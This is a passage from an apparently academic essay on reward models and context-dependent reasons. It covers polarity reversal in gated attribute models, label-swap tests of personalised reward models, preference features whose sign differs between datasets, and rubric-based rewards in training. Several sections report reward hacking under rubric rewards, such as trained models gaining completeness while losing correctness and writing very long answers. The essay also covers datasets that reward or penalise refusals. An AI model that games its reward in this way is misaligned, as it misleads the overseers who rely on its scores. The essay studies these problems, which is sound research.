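The smaller Llama model hardly reacted, although it had scored 85% when the context was a criterion from the reversal data. A model that responds to context in one test may therefore still fail to reverse its judgments in another. Even GPT-4 Turbo did not reverse all of its ordinary judgments. Doing so would have lowered its agreement to 28.0% on Chatbot Arena and 14.6% on Preference Bench.

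Fine-tuning on the reversal data helped a lot, even though those data avoid opposite criteria. But the fine-tuned model's 51.8% accuracy on Chatbot Arena could mean that it reversed about half of its judgments, or that quality had almost no effect on its scores. Average accuracy can't distinguish these possibilities, but the size and sign of the score difference in each comparison would help.

A related experiment by Pitis and colleagues roughly tests disabling. They told the models that they were playing a game of nonsense and should rate responses at random, so the ideal agreement with the labels is 50%. GPT-4 Turbo's agreement was almost exactly 50% on both datasets. On Preference Bench, Llama 3 8B Instruct still agreed with 73.8% of the labels, while the larger Llama 3 model agreed with only 28.9%. The larger model apparently favoured the worse responses, which isn't clearly a mistake,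 because the models were also told that the response should make no sense.

Negative criteria are a better test of signs than the pizza essays because a response meets them by having less of everything that normally makes it good. If the preferred response originally scored higher on every attribute, and those scores stay the same, no nonnegative weights can make it lose. But the responses still differ in many ways at once, so the worse one may score higher on something, such as brevity, and a gate could make it win by weighting brevity heavily. An evaluative head could also change its scores. For example, ArmoRM's instruction-following head processes the prompt, so it might score a bad response highly when the user asks for one.

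Asking for bad examples is a blunt test of polarity reversal, because a signed gate could pass by multiplying every weight by −1, which would make even honesty and safety count against a response. A more selective test uses a context where only some attributes should reverse. When a colleague has been laid off, for example, humour should count against a response while accuracy still counts in its favour.

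### Swapping the labels in a user's history

Recent work on personalised reward models has tested a different kind of context, a user's past choices. The usual approach puts a few of the user's earlier comparisons into the prompt and labels each response "chosen" or "rejected". Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested whether models use these labels. They swapped the labels in some of the earlier comparisons without changing the text of the responses, and checked whether the model changed its prediction about a new pair. They kept only swaps that implied the opposite preference for the new pair, and counted only predictions that had been right before the swap.

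Models that had the history in the prompt changed their prediction in 14.05% of cases on average. They made some use of the history, since including it raised one model's accuracy on its training data from 48% to 97%. But the same model reached only 53% on new prompts, so it had probably learned shortcuts from the text of the histories. At that accuracy, many of its correct predictions must have been luck, which helps explain why they didn't depend on the labels.

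Telling the model to pay attention to the labels didn't reliably help. For a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, the flip rate rose from 6.83% to 8.98% on one dataset and fell from 20.82% to 8.17% on another.

Wang and colleagues got much better results by using the history to adjust some of the model's parameters. Their method, P-TTT, updates a matrix *W* after each earlier comparison:

$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\, v\,(k^{+} - k^{-})^{\top}$$

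Here *k*⁺ and *k*⁻ are internal activations for the chosen and rejected responses, *v* is a direction associated with high reward, and η is the step size. Swapping the labels exchanges *k*⁺ and *k*⁻, so the update keeps its size but changes sign. For a simplified model with one such layer, Wang and colleagues prove that reversing every label in the history exactly reverses the history's effect on the difference in reward between two new responses.

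Reversing the labels in the history may not change the prediction, because the model also has a preference without the history. If a response leads by 0.2 without the history and the history adds 0.5, reversing the labels turns a lead of 0.7 into a deficit of 0.3. If the history adds only 0.1, the lead falls from 0.3 to 0.1 and the response still leads. In the experiments, P-TTT's average flip rate was 77.81%. Its accuracy on new prompts was 61% to 75%, depending on the dataset and which of two small language models it used.

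These flips are preference reversals, but they don't require polarity reversals. Two of the three datasets use simulated users who each care about one rating, such as helpfulness or honesty, and always prefer the response with the higher rating. Wang and colleagues discarded any label swap that none of their simulated users could have produced, so swapping all the labels in the history of a user who cares about honesty produces the history of a user who cares about a different rating, not one who likes dishonest answers. Moving all the weight from honesty to another rating, such as helpfulness, would account for the change. The third dataset gives its users different weighted combinations of ten reward models, so they too differ in how they combine a shared set of scores.

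### Features that change sign between datasets

A reward model's failure to represent reversals matters little unless some attributes change sign in developers' training data. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that some do in *What's In My Human Feedback?*. They looked for recurring differences between the two responses in each comparison using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a complicated representation into a small number of active features. A language model then described each feature in words, and a regression estimated how much the feature raised or lowered a response's chance of winning, after controlling for length.

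To compare datasets, they chose a set of fairly general features and had a language model mark which response showed more of each, in 10,000 comparisons per dataset. Several features changed sign:

| Feature | Raises the chance of winning | Lowers the chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Flippant joke | Reddit, Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF |
| Informal, expressive tone | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
| Critical stance that stresses harms | Reddit | Community Alignment |

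(PRISM and Community Alignment collected judgments on conversations about people's values.)

Refusals show a similar conflict. Engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowers a response's chance of winning by 14 percentage points in HH-RLHF, whereas refusing lowers it by 31 points in Chatbot Arena. Reward models learn these preferences. One that Movva and colleagues trained on Arena data chose the safe response in only 8.9% of safety tests, where guessing would have given 25%. After they reversed the labels of the 1,000 comparisons that most strongly showed the preference against refusing, the figure rose to 46.2%.

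So a developer who pools such datasets will have some comparisons in which a feature predicts winning and others in which the same feature predicts losing. This is weaker evidence than a matched pair would give, because the datasets have different prompts, annotators and sources of responses, and the regression controls only for length. Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure the features cause people's choices. For example, jokes on Reddit may be wittier than those by an early language model, so the datasets may differ in the quality of the jokes rather than in what people think of joking.

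One of their own findings shows that an attribute's sign can be misleading. Stressing sustainability lowers a response's chance of winning in Community Alignment by 34 points, although three quarters of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. The examples suggest that the annotators disliked the emphasis on sustainability because it was irrelevant to the user's request. If so, a model that learned to penalise sustainability would be wrong about prompts where the environment matters.

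Comparing individuals within one dataset avoids some of these problems. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowers a response's chance of winning by 48 percentage points overall, yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. They learned a personal coefficient for this feature, which could be positive or negative, from up to 16 of each annotator's conversations. This improved predictions of the annotators' other choices by a modest but statistically significant amount.

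Averages can easily hide polarity reversals. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* sorts a reward model's features into positive and negative by whether they correlate with human preferences across a benchmark. A feature that usually helps could therefore count as positive even if it sometimes hurts.

### A test for gated attribute models

None of these experiments tested a reward model that, like ArmoRM, combines attribute scores with a gate. Checking the signs of ArmoRM's gating weights would be uninformative, because the softmax makes them all positive. It is still unknown whether the whole model, including its heads and its verbosity correction, can raise the reward for a feature of the text in one context and lower it for the same feature in another.

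The test would use matched pairs like the two farewell messages, covering features that plausibly reverse, such as humour, length and apologies. People who haven't seen the model's scores should confirm that each pair differs mainly in the intended feature and that their own preference changes with the context. Other pairs should differ in a feature that ought to keep its polarity, such as factual accuracy, to catch a model that reverses its preference on every feature. Each pair also needs a decoy context. If the prompt says that the user's sister was laid off but the colleague is retiring, the funnier message should still score higher, and a model that reacts to the words "laid off" will get this wrong.

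A pair should count as a success only if the model gets the sign right in both main contexts. Under this rule, a model that always prefers the funnier message scores 0%, whereas ordinary accuracy would give it 50%. Random guessing would score 25%.

With a gated model, the tester can also find out where a reversal comes from. The gate and the heads both depend on the prompt, but nothing prevents the tester from giving them different ones. Let the gate use prompt *p* and the heads use prompt *q*:

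$$D(p,q) = \sum_i w_i(p)\,\bigl[s_i'(q,A) - s_i'(q,B)\bigr]$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model has only two attributes, enjoyment and helpfulness. For the retirement, the funnier message scores 0.4 higher on enjoyment and 0.2 higher on helpfulness. For the layoff, it still scores 0.4 higher on enjoyment but 0.5 lower on helpfulness. The gate weights the two attributes equally for the retirement, and at 0.3 and 0.7 for the layoff. The funnier message's lead is then:

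| Prompt given to the gate | Heads use the retirement prompt | Heads use the layoff prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Retirement | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| Layoff | 0.26 | −0.23 |

The sign changes every time the heads' prompt changes, and only then. This model passes the test because its helpfulness head has learned to score jokes lower when they are unwelcome, and the gate only makes the effect larger. If changing the gate's prompt alone had changed the sign, the two messages would have to differ in opposite directions on at least two attributes, and the tester should check whether they were really matched.

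A developer could measure how much the nonnegative weights hurt performance by training a second gate without the softmax, on the same comparisons and with the same frozen heads, and running the test on both. The second gate, which allows negative weights, should do better mainly on pairs where the heads give the funnier or longer response the same advantage in both contexts. It might also do worse on the accuracy pairs, where requiring nonnegative weights protects against noisy labels. If both effects appear, that would be a reason to allow negative weights only for humour and length.

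## Criteria written for each prompt instead of fixed attributes

A signed weight lets humour count against a response, but only if humour is already on the list of attributes. Instead of a fixed list, many developers now use a rubric, a set of criteria that a person or a language model writes for each prompt. The writer decides how many points each criterion is worth and whether it counts for or against a response, so no gate has to reverse its sign later.

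### Points for and points against

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known example, although its main purpose is to test language models rather than train them. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, describes it as a set of 5,000 health conversations, developed with 262 physicians across 60 countries. Each conversation has its own criteria, which physicians wrote. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), which uses the benchmark, explains the scoring. A criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, but never zero, and the negative points are for things a response shouldn't do. A language model acts as judge and decides which criteria the response meets. The score for a conversation is

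$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j p_j z_j}{\sum_{j:\,p_j>0} p_j}$$

where *p*ⱼ is the number of points for criterion *j*, and *z*ⱼ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 otherwise. The denominator is the most a response can earn, so a perfect response scores 1 and a harmful one can score below zero.

Here are two invented rubrics for the requests for jokes about a colleague:

| Criterion | Friendly speech | Humiliation |
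|---|---|---|
| Is funny | +7 | −3 |
| Could be read aloud as a speech | +3 | – |
| Makes jokes at the colleague's expense | – | −8 |
| Offers to write something kinder | – | +10 |

The three candidate responses then get these scores:

| Response | Friendly speech | Humiliation |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp jokes | 1.0 | −1.1 |
| Flat jokes | 0.3 | −0.8 |
| Polite reply | 0 | 1.0 |

Jokes at the colleague's expense lose 8 points in the second rubric and don't appear in the first. The cruel purpose enables a new reason against the response rather than reversing the polarity of an existing one, because such jokes count for nothing in the friendly case. Humour does reverse, from +7 to −3, but only because the writer thought to include it in the second rubric. Without that criterion, the sharp and flat jokes would tie at −0.8.

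Rubrics can represent all five roles if the condition that changes a reason's role is in the prompt. The rubric's writer amplifies or attenuates a reason by changing its points, disables it by leaving it out, enables it by including it, and reverses it by changing the sign. Conditions in the response are harder to represent because the points stay the same for every response to the prompt. Separate criteria for apologising and for correcting a mistake therefore have the same limit as separate attributes. But the writer can combine them into one criterion, "apologises and corrects the mistake", which works like a product of two attributes.

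The conversion from points to a reward can undo some of this. Developers often want rewards between 0 and 1, and one common method replaces negative scores with zero. Both sets of cruel jokes would then get zero, and the reversal of humour would disappear. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula that avoids the problem by giving credit for *not* meeting a negative criterion:

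$$R = \frac{\sum_{j:\,p_j>0} p_j z_j + \sum_{j:\,p_j<0} |p_j|(1-z_j)}{\sum_j |p_j|}$$

For the cruel request, the polite reply scores 1, the flat jokes 0.14 and the sharp jokes 0. For any one prompt, this formula only adds a constant to the signed total and divides by another constant, so the ranking doesn't change. It works the same way as pairing an attribute with its opposite.

### Rubrics as training rewards

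Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a seven-billion-parameter language model on medicine and science. A stronger language model wrote a rubric for each question, using a reference answer. The rubrics had 7.5 criteria on average. Another model judged the responses, and Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of computing the reward. In one, the judge checked each criterion separately, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the response met. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the response a single rating from 1 to 10.

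The model was trained with GRPO, which generates several responses to the same prompt (16 in this case) and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Because the model learns only from differences within a group, rubrics for different prompts don't need comparable scales.

The table shows results on 1,000 held-out HealthBench conversations. The judge gave a single rating in every row.

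| What the judge had to go on | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The question and response only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric generated without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric generated from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

Training on rubrics improved scores on HealthBench, although HealthBench is itself scored with rubrics, which may favour models trained on them. Rubrics written for each question did better than a fixed list, but the list had only four equally weighted criteria (correct, complete, concise and useful), so the comparison is weak evidence about a gate that can reweight 19 attributes. The list also assumed atomism about concision, since it counted concision as a merit on every prompt.

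The rubrics include "pitfalls", meaning mistakes that a response should avoid. The model that wrote the rubrics gave desirable features between 1 and 5 points and pitfalls −1 or −2. For the weighted sum, however, Gunjal and colleagues phrased pitfalls positively, as in "avoids misinformation", and gave them a positive weight of 0.9. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3.

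The pitfalls seem to have made little difference, since in a separate comparison the trained model scored 37.2% with or without them. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that good pitfalls are hard to write because the writer must anticipate a model's mistakes. Removing the labels that marked each criterion's importance raised the score slightly, to 38.8%. Choosing which criteria to include may therefore matter more than weighting them finely.

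Two published examples show how easily polarity can go wrong. A medical pitfall worth −1 describes a response that "does not mention" the risks of correcting a patient's acidosis too quickly. A response that leaves out the risks meets this criterion and correctly loses a point. A chemistry pitfall, also worth −1, says the answer "must not" make a certain mistaken assumption about solubility. A response that avoids the mistake meets this criterion, so it would lose a point for being right. The other criteria for that question are worth 24 points. If a judge applied the original points literally, a response that met all of those other criteria would score 24/23, or 1.04, if it made the mistake and 1.00 if it didn't. The positive wording in the experiments avoids this error, but anyone who reuses the published points would have to check for it.

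### Criteria that depend on other criteria

In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) link the criteria in a rubric to handle conditions in the response. They start with signed weights for each prompt, and before training their system also marks which criteria depend on others. An "activation" link means that one criterion should count only if another holds, and a "prerequisite" link means that one should count for less if another fails.

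The judge estimates the probability *p*ᵢ that a response meets criterion *i*. The system then reduces this number for each criterion *j* on which *i* depends:

$$q_i = p_i \prod_j \bigl[q_j + (1-q_j)\,\lambda\bigr]$$

The reward uses *q*ᵢ in place of *p*ᵢ. Here λ is the share of credit that remains if the condition fails. It is 0 for an activation link, 0.2 for a strong prerequisite and 0.6 for a weak one. Suppose a response certainly apologises but has only a 10% chance of having corrected the mistake. The apology then gets 0.10 of its full credit with an activation link, 0.28 with a strong prerequisite and 0.64 with a weak one.

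Activation links represent enablers, including enablers of reasons against a response. For example, a penalty for leaving out a caveat about medical uncertainty can apply only if the response gives clinical advice. A missing prerequisite acts as an attenuator. No link can increase a criterion's effect or change its sign. However, a rubric writer could list the apology twice, once at −4 with no links and once at +10 with an activation link from the correction. An apology would then add 6 points if the response also includes a correction and subtract 4 if it doesn't. A gate that depends only on the prompt can't produce this reversal, even if the gate is signed.

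The links improved training. With one model, the average score on three benchmarks was 72.6, compared with 66.4 for an ordinary weighted sum. A stricter version that cancelled a criterion completely whenever its condition seemed to fail scored 64.0, worse than having no links. Lv and colleagues think all-or-nothing rules are fragile because judges make mistakes. Vetoes did better in *CARE*, where they blocked specific tricks, so the value of a strict rule probably depends on how reliably the judge can check its condition.

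### Reward models that read or write principles

A developer can give criteria to the reward model as text instead of turning them into points. In *SALMON* (2023), an early example, the reward model takes a list of principles along with the prompt and response, and outputs a single number. In one demonstration, the researchers used the same model to choose the best of 64 responses under three sets of principles, which emphasised helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty. They picked the examples by hand, so the demonstration shows what the model can do but not how reliably it does it.

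A written principle can express any of the five roles. "Jokes are welcome, unless the user wants to hurt someone" contains a disabler, and adding "in which case the funnier the joke, the worse the response" makes it a reversal. But the reward model may not follow the principle. When Pitis and colleagues told reward models that the user wanted bad examples, one of the smaller models hardly changed its ratings. Training such models on pairs of opposite principles, with the preferred response swapped, would be a sensible precaution.

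In April 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described DeepSeek-GRM, a reward model that writes its own principles. Given a query and one or more responses, it writes principles suited to that query, critiques the responses against them, and scores each response from 1 to 10. During training, it received a reward when its scores favoured the response known to be better. The principles can represent all five roles, even when the relevant condition is in the response, because the model sees the responses before it writes the principles.

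The model may write different principles each time it runs, so DeepSeek runs it several times and adds up the scores. Suppose that in two of three runs on the cruel request it writes a principle against helping to humiliate people, and scores the jokes 2 and the polite reply 9. In the third run it writes that a speech should be entertaining, and scores the jokes 8 and the polite reply 3. The polite reply wins by 21 to 12. Adding up the scores can outweigh an occasional bad principle, but not one that the model writes every time.

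### Reasons as rules and reasons with learned weights

The philosopher John Horty represents reasons as default rules, which lead from a fact to a conclusion unless something interferes. "I promised to meet you, so I should go" is a default, and so is "a child is in danger, so I should help". If both apply, the default with the higher priority wins, but the promise remains a reason. A default can also exclude another default. "The promise was made under threat, so ignore the rule about promises" excludes the first default, and the promise is then not a reason. Horty's system therefore distinguishes an outweighed reason from a disabled one, which a total score doesn't. A reversal takes two defaults. For the drug that swaps red and blue, one default excludes the rule that things that look red are red, and another leads from "it looks red and I took the drug" to "it isn't red". The second default's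 premise includes the drug, so this resembles handling a reversal by redescribing the reason as a fuller fact. Defaults can also change the priorities of other defaults, which allows for amplifiers and attenuators, but a ranking doesn't show how much more one reason weighs than another.

Somebody still has to supply the priorities. In a 2024 paper on machine ethics, Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit instead estimate numerical weights for reasons from cases where an act is already known to be required, forbidden or permissible. If the rescue is required despite the promise, for example, the reason to rescue must weigh more than the promise. A search procedure looks for weights that reproduce the known verdicts, and the resulting weights then determine verdicts on new cases. Knoks and Slavkovik count this among the few approaches in machine ethics that use reasons. The weights are easy to inspect,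 but a single weight for each reason can't capture a reversal unless the reason's description includes the context.

### When the criteria are wrong

Whoever writes the rubric now makes the holistic judgement, as an evaluative head does for a fixed attribute. Rubrics for different prompts need not agree with each other, which a particularist might welcome. But the quality of the reward then depends on how well the writer judges. When Gunjal and colleagues had models ranging from seven billion parameters to frontier size write rubrics without reference answers, the trained model's score ranged from 31.1% to 34.2% depending on which model wrote them.

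*Correction: the writers in that comparison ranged from a model with seven billion parameters to GPT-4o.*

Giving a criterion the wrong sign does more damage than leaving it out. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic rewards, reports that negated rubrics reduced scores from 23.4 to 2.9, whereas incomplete rubrics did gradual harm. This makes sense because an incomplete rubric still tends to favor better responses.

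Incomplete rubrics can still mislead training. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical rubrics with a fairly accurate judge, then had three stronger models compare its responses with those of the untrained model. The stronger models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they weren't. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

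Their explanation is that rubrics mostly reward a response for including particular content. Such criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. Every weight in their data was positive, although their formula allows negative ones. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it might mislead or ramble.

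*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding scores together. In a weighted sum, a response can miss the one decision that matters and make up the points with unwanted advice. The researchers trained a small model on medical rubrics, trying different ways of combining the criteria. They measured how well it met HealthBench's criteria for each conversation ("coverage") and how well it met physicians' criteria withheld from training ("appropriateness").

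| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a veto | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Changing only how the criteria were combined recovered a third or more of the lost appropriateness. This is good evidence that adding the criteria together is part of the problem, but no version came close to the untrained model. The model trained on the weighted sum wrote nearly 11,000 characters in response to a prompt that mentioned only a baby's fever, and it failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

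Both explanations are consistent with a holist's diagnosis. Adding a relevant fact improves a short answer but can make a long one worse by burying the instruction to call an ambulance. A rubric that gives each fact a fixed number of points counts it in the answer's favour however long the answer already is. Writing criteria for each prompt settles too early whether each criterion counts for or against a response, if that also depends on the rest of the response.

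Several recent methods try to reduce these problems. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, so that the model can't rely on a template that satisfies all of them. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) rewards precision by counting content only if it is necessary and factually correct. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the model's mistakes, which reduces the need to anticipate those mistakes. But a reward of 0.7 may then be based on different criteria early in training than it is later.

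### What a fixed list keeps

An auditor can examine 19 attributes one at a time, but the medical dataset that Gunjal and colleagues released contains about 155,000 criteria, too many to examine that way. Automatic checks can help, and *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) proposes some that analyze the rubric directly. The researchers planted defects in expert-written rubrics and could tell from their measurements which defect they had planted. But they measured only the size of the weights, not penalties, so the method hasn't been shown to catch a criterion with the wrong sign.

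Fixed attributes also have a more stable meaning. ArmoRM uses the same honesty head on every prompt, so a developer can compare average honesty scores across topics or between two versions of a language model. With rubrics, honesty may be worded differently from one prompt to the next, included in a broader criterion, or left out.

Fixed attributes also take less compute to score. ArmoRM produces all 19 scores in one pass over the response. A judge that checks 7.5 criteria separately for each of 16 responses makes 120 decisions per prompt. Mahmoud and colleagues reduce this to 16 runs by having the judge assess the whole rubric at once, but the judge must still write an explanation for each criterion.

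The dominance guarantee may be the strongest reason to keep a fixed list, because it covers every prompt, including future ones. A rubric's guarantee covers only its own criteria on its own prompt. An auditor would have to check every rubric, including a new one for each new prompt, to confirm that honesty never counts against a response.

Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, argue that guarantees of this general kind matter for trust. They imagine a hospital robot whose battery is low. It can either revive a patient now or recharge so that it can help others later. Recharging may have the higher expected utility, but people who saw the robot turn away would stop trusting it. They conclude that explicit principles should rule out some decisions in advance, whatever their expected utility.

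A developer could combine the two designs, much as a gate can allow negative weights for only some attributes. Honesty and safety would stay on a short fixed list with nonnegative weights, and criteria written for each prompt would cover humour, length and apologies. An auditor would have less to check but would still need to check the written criteria, because one such as "tells the user what they want to hear" could reward dishonesty without mentioning it.
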